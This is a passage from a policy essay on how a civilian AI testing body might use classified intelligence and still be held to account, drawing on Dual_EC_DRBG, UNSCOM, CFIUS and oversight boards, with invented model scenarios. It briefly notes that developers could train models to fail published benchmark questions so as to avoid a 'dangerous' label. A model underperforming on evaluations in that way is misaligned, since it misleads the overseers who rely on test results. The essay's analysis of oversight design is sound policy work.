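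Nobody outside the NSA has produced d, so the proof is incomplete. Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose it because it was so slow. This is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA. Felten thought a back door "highly likely", and Ron Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA method, thought it almost certain.

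An intruder who replaced Q could also use such a back door, though the NSA may have believed that only it could. Juniper Networks, an American company, had used the generator in its firewalls with a Q of its own. In 2012 somebody broke into Juniper's software and replaced that Q, which would have let the intruder read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper didn't discover the change until 2015.

### What the 2014 review found

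NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside advisory body, to review what had gone wrong, and seven experts wrote separate reports. NIST's staff frankly told the experts that they had asked whether the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. They blamed poor records, a small group that did not listen to outside criticism, and misplaced trust in the NSA.

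The experts differed over how harshly to judge NIST. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, thought its staff were probably too hard on themselves. Preneel called NIST negligent and said he lacked the evidence to decide whether it had been complicit. He lacked it partly because the experts needed help from the NSA, the agency that had probably caused NIST's mistake. The NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the experts could read it, and no one from the agency came to their main meeting.

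The committee recommended that NIST hire more experts and be able to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, when NIST had only a handful. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether any other standard would look unacceptable if everyone knew what the agency knew. Lipner thought it would be shortsighted to stop asking the NSA for advice, and the history of DES supports him. But he wanted NIST to publish an unclassified evaluation of every new standard, even when the NSA had done a secret one.

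NIST dropped Dual_EC_DRBG from its recommendations and began requiring its standards to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. It reported changes to its investments and methods (NIST, 2015) and finalised written procedures in March 2016 after two rounds of public comment. NIST still had a legal duty to consult the NSA.

### The competition for post-quantum standards

The biggest test of the new approach was choosing encryption that could withstand quantum computers. NIST had already run successful open competitions, including one that replaced DES with a cipher by two Belgians. In December 2016 it invited designs from anyone in the world, and 69 entered the first round. Entrants had to publish how their designs worked, and they had a strong incentive to look for faults in their competitors' designs.

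This public scrutiny eliminated some candidates that had looked strong. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, with a laptop over a weekend. A few months later two other researchers broke SIKE, which was still under consideration, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. The NSA had advised NIST during the process and told the operators of classified American networks to adopt some of the winning methods. This suggests that the NSA did not consider those methods weak.

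Daniel Bernstein, who co-wrote *Dual EC* and designed several of the entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. His complaint shows that an open competition lets outsiders test the winning design but not see every conversation behind the choice.

### UNSCOM and the hidden antennas

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the Gulf War in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. The inspectors had no satellites or spies, so they depended on governments for tips, photographs and staff.

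This help was valuable. In June 1991 American intelligence led inspectors to a convoy of Iraqi trucks carrying away undeclared machines for enriching uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air, but the inspectors photographed the convoy. UNSCOM also traced foreign suppliers' sales itself and learned that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological warfare agents.

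Iraq often seemed to know where the inspectors were going and moved evidence before they arrived. In February 1996 UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of the Iraqi units responsible, according to an account on Global Policy Forum's website. TIME reported that Israeli intelligence provided scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks, and that British analysts deciphered the traffic. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's leaders thought this had become too dangerous, and in spring 1998 American agencies took over with an automated device.

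The listening had a legitimate purpose, but the people who hid Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so a conversation about moving documents could reveal where he would sleep. In January 1999, newspapers reported that Washington had used the operation to penetrate his security forces. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* reports that, according to his confidants, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan was convinced of it. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials said that any such intelligence was a by-product of the inspections.

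That defence didn't cover the spying reported in March. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that American agencies had also placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams for three years without telling UNSCOM. Technicians had hidden antennas in the mission's monitoring equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this operation was unrelated to finding banned weapons. UNSCOM didn't benefit from the operation and couldn't refuse it because it didn't know about it.

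Iraq had stopped cooperating in the autumn of 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, so spying was not the only reason the inspections ended. But the reports of spying made it much harder for the inspectors to return. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found UN officials worried that the affair could damage the organization's other disarmament work. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and the accusation turned out to be partly true. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, but the new body had no weapons inspectors working in Iraq until November 2002. Western agencies therefore went almost four years without inspectors in the country who could have corrected their guesses.

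### The inspectors who checked the intelligence

The new body, UNMOVIC, tried to avoid its predecessor's problems. Its inspectors were UN employees, whereas many of UNSCOM's had been on loan from governments. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, welcomed tips from governments about where to look, but insisted that governments learn what UNMOVIC found only when the Security Council did.

This limited the intelligence inspectors received, because agencies tend to share more with people who give them something back. Blix complained that he received too little intelligence, and much of what he did get was poor. In June 2003 he said that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, and none of it involved weapons of mass destruction.

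In his report to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, disputed some of the central claims about Iraq, including that it had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA had asked for the evidence for weeks before the United States handed over copies of the supposed correspondence in February. IAEA staff compared the letters with public information and soon found obvious mistakes. One letter, dated October 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The American government had held copies since October 2002, and a State Department analyst had found them suspicious almost at once.

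The CIA also believed Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA's inspectors examined tubes and design drawings, interviewed Iraqi engineers, and concluded that the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets. The Energy Department's own centrifuge experts had already said much the same inside the American government, but the CIA's view had prevailed. A civilian body that heard only the majority opinion would have missed the Energy Department experts' better assessment.

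UNMOVIC checked part of a third claim, that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whom German intelligence had interviewed but American analysts had not. In February 2003 inspectors visited a building that he said trucks drove in and out of, and found a wall blocking the route he had described. He later admitted that he had made the story up.

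The inspectors were sometimes wrong and didn't claim to know everything. Blix suspected that Iraq still had banned weapons, and he told the Security Council that he needed months more to settle the remaining questions. ElBaradei went further on the nuclear programme, saying that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The inspectors also found real violations. They ruled that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, and by mid-March they had supervised the destruction of about 70 of them.

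Vice President Dick Cheney said on 16 March that ElBaradei was "wrong", and the invasion of Iraq began four days later. American investigators searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The IAEA did better than NIST partly because it had people who knew the subject. It had been dismantling Iraq's nuclear programme since 1991, so it could judge for itself whether a tube was suitable for a centrifuge. It also obtained the Niger uranium letters, whereas NIST had accepted an assurance about how the NSA had generated its elliptic-curve points. And it could publish its conclusion without asking the agency that had supplied the evidence.

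### How far the likeness to AI testing goes

The NIST case is relevant to CAISI, which is part of NIST. A classified benchmark for hacking ability raises some of the same doubts as a Q of unknown origin in Dual_EC_DRBG, because outsiders can't tell whether the people who built it had another purpose. But a biased benchmark could mislabel a model, whereas Dual_EC_DRBG made the products that used it less secure.

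NIST's remedy is also harder to apply to AI. A cipher is a short set of instructions that stays the same, so thousands of people can try to break it over decades. A company may give a few teams a few weeks to test an unreleased model, and may replace the model within months. CAISI could hold an open competition for testing methods, but if it published the exact questions, developers could train their models to answer them.

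Joint testing carries a risk fairly similar to that of the hidden antennas. Suppose a company lends the NSA a model for a safety evaluation, and the agency also uses it to look for ways into foreign networks. There is no public evidence that this has happened. If it did, the civilian body might know as little about it as UNSCOM knew about the antennas, and companies might blame that body anyway. They could respond more easily than Iraq, which was under orders from the Security Council, because a company in a voluntary scheme can decline to share its next model.

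Intelligence about a model should be easier to check than the intelligence about Iraq was. If an agency says that a model can break into a certain kind of system, a tester with the model and a copy of the system can try it. Claims about people are much harder to check. UNMOVIC's inspectors could visit the building that Curveball had described, but CAISI can't visit a terrorist group to see whether it is using a model to make a pathogen. CAISI would have to ask the agency how it knows, whether anyone has interviewed the source, and which analysts disagree.

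Both cases are also well known because something went wrong. Other bodies, such as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, have used secret intelligence for decades with less public controversy, but outsiders can't tell how often that intelligence was right.

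## How can an overseer use secret findings and still be held to account?

An overseer can keep the details of a finding secret and still be held to account if it publishes a rating, shows the company enough to dispute it, and lets an independent person with a security clearance check the rest. In 2026 the American government did little of this. It kept its benchmark for hacking ability secret, along with the rules of the scheme that depends on it. The board that Congress created to review secret counterterrorism programmes is down to one member. The courts might help a company if the government blocks its model, but probably not if the government only labels it.

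### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

If a tester publishes the steps a model took to break into a bank's network, somebody else can follow them. Publishing intelligence can be just as harmful. A report that a certain group keeps failing to grow a pathogen might alert the group's leader to an informant. Testers also hold company property, such as a model without safeguards or the details of how a developer trained it. Keeping test questions secret makes cheating harder, because a developer that wanted to avoid a "dangerous" label could train its model to fail published ones.

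These reasons apply to some parts of a test much more than to others.

| Part of a hacking benchmark | Harm from publishing it |
|---|---|
| Tasks and working attacks | High: attackers could copy them |
| Real systems that the tasks imitate | High: shows where the government sees weaknesses |
| Passing score | Some: a developer could aim just below it |
| Kinds of skill tested and number of tasks | Low |
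| Error rate | Low |
| Number of models tested and labelled | Low |

Secrecy makes it harder to catch scientific mistakes. Suppose a secret benchmark has 40 tasks and labels any model that solves at least half. A model that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run should not get the label, but it would pass by chance nearly a third of the time. With 400 tasks, that would happen only about 2.5% of the time. An outside statistician could spot this in minutes if the government published the number of tasks.

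A company can't argue effectively against a result if it doesn't know what the test measured. The public may be unable to tell whether a programme catches every dangerous model or none.

### Objections to the classified benchmark

The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 has all of these problems. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a developer can refuse to share its model but can't refuse the label the NSA gives it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Developers learn the NSA's assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might not hear why its model got the label.

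The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. Agencies that set public standards usually publish a draft and take comments, but nobody outside government got that chance here. The firm also thought foreign developers might face objections at home if they gave a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

The Federation of American Scientists worries that no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake by the NSA director, who both sets and applies the standard. The federation also objects that the order has no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early, and it wants NIST to publish some. This should be easy, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from a list of qualifications for hospitals and banks.

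In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's auditor. She adds that the public can't obtain the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. She is right about the order, but Congress can still demand a report or ask GAO to investigate. She also expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

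The order calls for a classified benchmark but doesn't describe the framework as classified. The White House still would not disclose who had seen the unpublished August framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Parts of the framework may well be sensitive, but publishing a rule about deadlines or appeals would not reveal attack methods.

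Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on September 3 that the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued to obtain the framework. Less than two weeks later, the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer called this kind of secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

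### The defence of secrecy, and Senator Budd's reply

The best defence of the classified benchmark is that a public one would be less effective. The main reason, which Hickok herself gives, is that adversaries could use a public benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. The NSA could also build tasks from flaws that nobody else knows about. These tasks would test whether a model can discover something new, whereas a model might solve a public task because it has read the answer. Publishing them would give attackers a working method.

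A defender could add that mistakes do little harm because the label restricts nothing. If the NSA wrongly calls a model "covered", the developer can decline to share it with the government and still release it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* even praises the benchmark, arguing that a workable mandatory system would need a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

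But this defence weakens as the label matters more. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If that is right, or if Congress later builds a mandatory system on the benchmark, a company could lose months of sales because of a wrong label. Secrecy is much harder to justify for a licence than for an advisory test.

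Senator Budd argued that CAISI should publish its findings because they help outside researchers, and he did so without attacking the NSA. In the letter his office published, he noted that AI companies regularly rely on these researchers to look for weaknesses in their models. He also said that CAISI's published research on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He sent copies to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, and four other senior officials.

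Budd's argument is strongest for models that anyone can already download, some of which CAISI still reports on, and weaker for an unreleased American model with an unfixed flaw. He asks CAISI to publish "to the extent possible", but someone has to decide what is possible, and under the classification rules that may be the agency that supplied the secret.

### Three versions of one finding

Tiered disclosure is a way to decide in advance who sees which findings. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed it for a possible new testing body in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026). Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, a civilian agency. They want the body to produce unclassified ratings, findings that only the laboratory sees, and classified details of what a model can do. A small group with security clearances would handle the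 classified material.

Suppose civilian testers find that a hypothetical model called Heron can take control of a common type of industrial controller in 7 of 10 attempts, partly by using a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. On that evidence, they would rate the danger "moderate". An intelligence agency then tells the oversight body's cleared staff that a foreign group has been trying to break into water companies that use this controller, but is stuck at a step Heron can perform, so the body raises the rating to "high".

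| Version | Who reads it | What they learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rating | Anyone | Heron's rating is "high" for attacks on industrial systems; the test date; that the rating relies partly on secret information | The controller, the method and the foreign group |
| Confidential report | Heron's developer | What Heron did in all ten attempts, and which safeguards failed | The foreign group, and so the reason the rating isn't "moderate" |
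| Classified annex | Cleared officials and reviewers | Who the group is, how the agency knows and how confident it is | Perhaps the identity of the agency's source |

The developer can use the confidential report to fix the safeguards and repeat the test. Repeating it would be worthwhile because 7 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. But the developer can't dispute the intelligence that moved the rating from "moderate" to "high", because that intelligence is in an annex it can't read. The scheme therefore works only if an independent reviewer can read the annex.

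The three versions also leave out the controller's manufacturer, which needs a description of the flaw but is not entitled to the developer's secrets or the agency's. The body would have to write a fourth version for it. The body would also have to be careful about when it changed ratings. If Heron's rating rose on a day when nobody had run a new test, the foreign group might guess that somebody was watching it. Reviewing every rating on fixed dates would make such a rise less noticeable.

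Governments already do similar things. American intelligence reports often include a less secret version below a "tearline", which officials can share with people who have lower clearances or none. From 2010, Britain ran a centre near Oxford where cleared staff examined equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. An oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published yearly reports. Its 2019 report said the board could give "only limited assurance" about the risks, and it included surprisingly specific findings, such as that one product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, a sign of careless engineering. The report also said that the National Cyber Security Centre didn't believe the Chinese state had caused the defects, which readers had to take on trust.

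Nguyen and colleagues want the tiers in place "from day one, because national-security designations expand when left undefined". Events in the summer of 2026 support their view. CAISI had no public rule on which findings about American models it could release, and when officials became nervous, they blocked nearly all of them. A rule written in advance wouldn't stop a determined White House from doing the same, but the public could see that the rule had been broken.

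### What does a company have a right to see?

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small companies in Oregon to build wind farms. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, told Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the sites and remove everything it had put there. The government did not tell Ralls what evidence it had relied on.

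The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that this violated the company's constitutional right to due process. Before the government took its property, Ralls should have had notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The court did not require the government to show the classified evidence, and it did not consider whether the wind farms were dangerous. It also rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up its rights by buying the companies without first asking for approval. An AI developer that skipped the voluntary scheme and later had its model blocked could cite that part of the ruling in its favor.

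*Ralls* probably wouldn't help a developer that has only received the "covered" label. The developer must first show that the government took away something the Constitution protects, and in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone isn't enough. A label with consequences is easier to challenge. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to suspend the Pentagon's decision to call it a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The judge found weak evidence for the designation, including an award that Xiaomi's founder had received for his services to Chinese socialism.

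The export controls that took two Anthropic models out of circulation in June 2026 come closer to *Ralls*, because the company lost the use of a finished product, even in its home market. But courts have long held that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreigners, and Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary legal challenges. A due process claim would still be possible, and Anthropic could have argued that an order that also shut down a model for Americans went well beyond foreign trade. Nobody tested this, because Commerce lifted the controls within weeks. A request to delay a release, like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, is even harder to challenge, since the company agreed to it.

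If the government tried to turn the scheme into a compulsory licence, a company could win without seeing any evidence, by making the simpler argument that the order relies on no existing statute that would allow one. The legal site Just Security pointed out the lack of a statute in June and predicted that courts would quickly stop such a licence.

*Ralls* covers only unclassified evidence, which is its biggest limit. If a model's whole test record is classified, the company may have a right to see very little. Tiered disclosure would help, because the developer would get a confidential but unclassified report that it could answer point by point.

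British courts use another method in some cases involving secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the evidence and argues against it on behalf of the person who isn't allowed to see it. The advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing the secrets. In 2009 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which severely restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must at least learn the gist of the case against them. Later judges haven't extended that right to every kind of case, so a company contesting a label might not get it. A special advocate with technical help could still question how good the agency's information is, which Heron's developer can't do.

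### Who can look behind the secrecy?

Someone other than the company also needs to check whether the overseer is doing its job. In the United States, four kinds of reviewer could do this.

| Reviewer | What it can see or compel | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Secret briefings and documents; can issue subpoenas and cut budgets | Reports, usually after the executive has removed secrets |
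| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records; can subpoena documents from companies | Unclassified reports and summaries |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agencies' secret documents and staff; can seek subpoenas for outsiders through the attorney general | Unclassified reports |
| Cleared outside experts | Whatever the agency agrees to show them | Whatever the agency agrees to clear |

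The intelligence committees have the most formal power. Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate can vote to publish a secret over the president's objection, but it is not known to have done so. The committees normally negotiate with the executive branch instead. In April 2014 the Senate committee voted to release a summary of its report on the CIA's torture of prisoners, and it took until December to agree on what to black out. During the investigation, CIA employees had searched computers that the committee's staff were using. The committee also depended on the executive branch in a smaller dispute in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, the committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat had to write to the attorney general and the director of national intelligence asking them to finish declassifying a document from the secret surveillance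 court.

The committees also oversee the intelligence agencies, while the Senate's commerce committee oversees NIST and therefore CAISI. A benchmark built by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA falls under several committees, and each could assume that another is checking it.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate, so they know where the records are. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's secret applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. He found 17 significant errors and omissions that the surveillance court's judges had missed. The NSA also has an inspector general, who could check whether its director applied the threshold to every company in the same way, which would be useful during a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. But inspectors general are mostly auditors and lawyers, and might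 struggle to judge whether the threshold made scientific sense. They are also easy to remove. The Trump administration fired inspectors general across the government within weeks of taking office (Hendrix, *Watching the Watchers*, 2025).

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board once showed how well this kind of review can work. Officials had defended the NSA's mass surveillance by saying it had helped to stop dozens of terrorist plots. The board, which could read the classified files, examined one programme, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

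The board was always small. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* reports that in 2023 the board had 25 staff, only one of them listed as a technologist, and $12.3 million to cover every American counterterrorism programme. The Justice Department's inspector general had $149 million. The board must publish as much as secrecy law allows, but a member complained that it had not tried to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA system for searching intercepted data. Its mandate is limited to counterterrorism, so it probably couldn't investigate the hacking benchmark even if it were fully functioning.

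The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, including the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. That left one member, Beth Williams, a Republican, and the board two short of a quorum. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled in May that Felten and a colleague, Travis LeBlanc, could be fired only for cause. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal. The judges later paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). According to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, the outcome in summer 2026 gave the president unlimited authority to fire members of independent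 agencies. The board's own case was still undecided in mid-November (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*), but its former members' chances look poor.

The board's staff still produce reports. Williams explained in February 2025 that an October 2024 policy lets the board release staff work as long as one member remains. One such report, in April 2026, largely praised Section 702, a law that allowed agencies to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. It warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched the data for information about Americans too rarely. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said the report gave one person's view and not the board's.

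The report may be right about Section 702, but outsiders can't see the evidence. They used to have some reason to trust the board because members from both parties had read the same files. When the full board reported on Section 702 in 2023, it split three to two over whether a court should approve searches for Americans' communications, and readers could compare the two sides' arguments. Williams's term ended in January 2026, and members can stay for at most a year after their terms end. Unless the Senate confirms somebody, the board will have no members after January 29, 2027, and under the current policy its staff will not be able to publish.

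Cleared outside experts are the easiest reviewers to add, because an agency can simply invite them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess the classified benchmark. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would judge. The government would still make the final decision. But the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would not be independent of the agency whose work they were checking.

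In 1993 the NSA let five outside cryptographers examine Skipjack, the classified cipher in the government's unpopular scheme for keeping spare keys to people's devices. They reported publicly that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack. They also calculated that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what it then cost to try every key of the older DES cipher. Readers could check that figure themselves. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, which doubled the work 24 times, and the cryptographers assumed that computing costs halve every 18 months.

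The five experts' verdict on the cipher has held up. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, researchers soon broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not the full cipher. The experts' report covered only the cipher, however, and the system around it had a flaw. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T experimented with one of the government's encryption cards and found that a user could disable the spare-key feature in about 42 minutes and keep the strong encryption. He was able to find this without a clearance because he had a card to test.

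## Which designs could give a civilian body both intelligence and independence?

The most promising design is a civilian body that makes its own decisions while the law requires intelligence agencies to tell it what they know. The United States already reviews foreign investments in roughly this way. That process is too slow to deal with a theft in progress, so an AI body would also need a quick way to warn companies. It would also need a few staff with security clearances who could use classified information to improve its tests. No government is publicly known to have tried this combination on AI models. A centre run by intelligence agencies would probably be the fastest design, though, and one funded by industry could probably pay its testers the most.

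### A model worth stealing

An invented case helps show how the designs differ. A company plans to release a model called Kestrel in 30 days. In the company's tests, Kestrel took over a simulated office network in eight of ten attempts, far more than any earlier model. Meanwhile, an intelligence agency intercepts a message suggesting that a foreign state has bribed a contractor at the company's data centre to copy the model. The agency isn't sure the message is genuine. If police suddenly arrested the contractor, the foreign state might realise that somebody was reading its messages.

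The government has to decide whether to ask for a delay and whether to warn the company. A delay wouldn't stop the contractor, because Kestrel already exists. News of the plot could even be a reason to give hospitals and banks the model early, since they may soon face a foreign state that has it.

The warning is more urgent. If the contractor has a 2% chance of succeeding on any given day, the chance that he has copied the model within n days is

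1 − 0.98^n.

That is 4% after two days, 45% after 30 days and 84% after 90. A government could therefore decide carefully and sensibly about the release and still lose the model.

### A testing centre inside the intelligence community

In May 2026, Commerce officials resisted a plan to put a large evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, where its testers could have worked alongside the analysts who follow foreign hackers. The argument for this became much stronger with Mythos, which had found more than 10,000 unknown flaws across the major operating systems and web browsers, according to The Next Web. Civilian testers usually can't tell which of these flaws a foreign army is already using.

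The centre could know about both Kestrel's skill and the bribed contractor within a day, and it could phone the company that evening. But it might decide not to, because counterintelligence officers sometimes prefer to watch a spy for a while to find out who is paying him and what else they want. That might be the right choice for the country, but the company would surely want to know, and nobody at the centre would have the job of representing the company's interests. The centre would also hold a copy of a model that other intelligence officers might like to use for hacking.

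A government could reduce these problems by limiting the centre to tests of hacking and leaving the final decision to civilians. The result would be much closer to one of the other designs.

### A civilian lead with a small cleared group

Nguyen and colleagues want threat intelligence to "sharpen test design without the government writing the tests". A small group with clearances inside the intelligence community would read the secret reports, and institutions outside government would run the tests. They suggest, for example, pairing RAND, a research institute with decades of experience in classified work, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which specialises in civil and political rights. A similar group with clearances could also advise a public body such as CAISI or AISI.

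In Kestrel's case, the group might read about the contractor and ask the testers what the model does with its safeguards removed. The testers would choose the tasks and grade the answers, and they wouldn't need to know why the group had asked. Most of them could therefore work without clearances, which would make it easier to hire foreigners and publish methods.

The group's employer affects both its access to secrets and its independence. Agencies will probably show more to their own staff, but those staff depend on the agencies for promotion. Staff employed by the civilian body would be more willing to push for an awkward test but might see fewer secrets. A mixed group under a head chosen by the civilian body may be a reasonable compromise.

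If the testers accept every agency suggestion for years, the agencies are in effect writing the tests. The civilian body could publish how many suggestions it received and how many it declined, which would reveal almost nothing secret.

Kestrel's testers might finish in two or three weeks, and the head of the civilian body would then decide on a rating. By then the contractor could have copied the model. Someone in the cleared group would have to make sure the company got a warning, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say whose job that would be.

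### A required threat assessment from an agency with no vote

CFIUS, the foreign investment committee that told Ralls to stop building its wind farms, has a more formal arrangement. The Treasury chairs the committee, and eight other departments and offices have votes. The director of national intelligence is a member without a vote and has "no policy role" beyond providing analysis. For each deal, the director must deliver a written threat analysis within 30 days of the committee accepting the case, and must include the views of all relevant intelligence agencies.

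The intelligence agencies analyse the threat, which is what the foreign buyer intends and is able to do. The committee combines this analysis with judgements about the vulnerability, which is whatever makes the American business easy to exploit, and about the consequences for national security if the buyer exploited it. A hostile buyer may pose little risk if the business is a bakery, for example. The committee makes the overall judgement.

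This division would suit AI well, because neither the agency nor the testers would need to pretend to know the other's subject.

Congress wrote the director's role into law in 2007 after a dispute over Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai. CFIUS had approved the company's takeover of operations at several American ports. A senator then released part of a document in which the Coast Guard said that gaps in the intelligence had prevented an overall assessment of the threat. The Coast Guard replied that the excerpt was out of context and that other agencies had since settled its concerns, but the company gave up the American operations anyway. A required assessment makes gaps in the intelligence harder to overlook, though it doesn't fill them.

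An agency without a vote can still have a great deal of influence, since few officials want to approve something that intelligence analysts have called dangerous. The NSA's views can reach CFIUS both through intelligence reports and through the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has a vote on the committee.

The CFIUS timetable would be far too slow for Kestrel. The assessment can take most of an initial 45-day review. The committee can then investigate for another 45 days, and the president has 15 more to decide, for a total of up to 105 days. An AI body would need the assessment within about a week, and a separate rule would have to require agencies to pass on any urgent threat at once. Hurried assessments will be wrong more often, so the agency would have to send corrections as it learned more.

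With those changes, the civilian body's cleared decision-makers would have a written account of the plot against Kestrel, including how confident the agency was and whether any other agency disagreed. They could compare it with the test results and decide for themselves. The company would see only the unclassified part. An inspector could later read both documents and judge whether the body had ignored the intelligence or simply followed it.

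### A civilian commission with a military liaison

In 1946, Congress took the atomic programme away from the army and gave it to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians. The Atomic Energy Act also created a Military Liaison Committee of army and navy representatives. The commission had to consult the liaison committee on bombs, nuclear material for military research and the secrecy of weapons information, and the two bodies had to keep each other "fully informed". If the liaison committee thought the commission was harming defence, it could complain to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy. Either secretary could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final.

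This arrangement guarantees the armed forces a hearing without giving them control, and it sends serious disagreements to someone voters can remove. In July 1948 the military asked for custody of the country's atomic bombs, and President Truman left them with the Atomic Energy Commission. In late 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, as did the commissioners, by three votes to two. The military wanted the bomb, and Truman ordered work on it in January 1950.

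An elected president made both decisions, so neither was a case of capture. But the commission's everyday work focused heavily on weapons. The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs in 1947 to about 300 in 1950. A civilian body can formally keep the final say and still spend most of its effort on what the armed forces need.

An AI commission of this kind would hear about the plot against Kestrel because its liaison officers would have a duty to report it. The commission would also have to tell the officers everything about Kestrel's hacking skill, which the officers might want to use. The commission could act within days if the two sides agreed, but if the officers wanted to hold Kestrel back and the commissioners didn't, the dispute could go to the president. Truman took about three months to decide on the hydrogen bomb. If a president took that long over Kestrel, it would already have been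 on sale for two months.

### An industry-funded body

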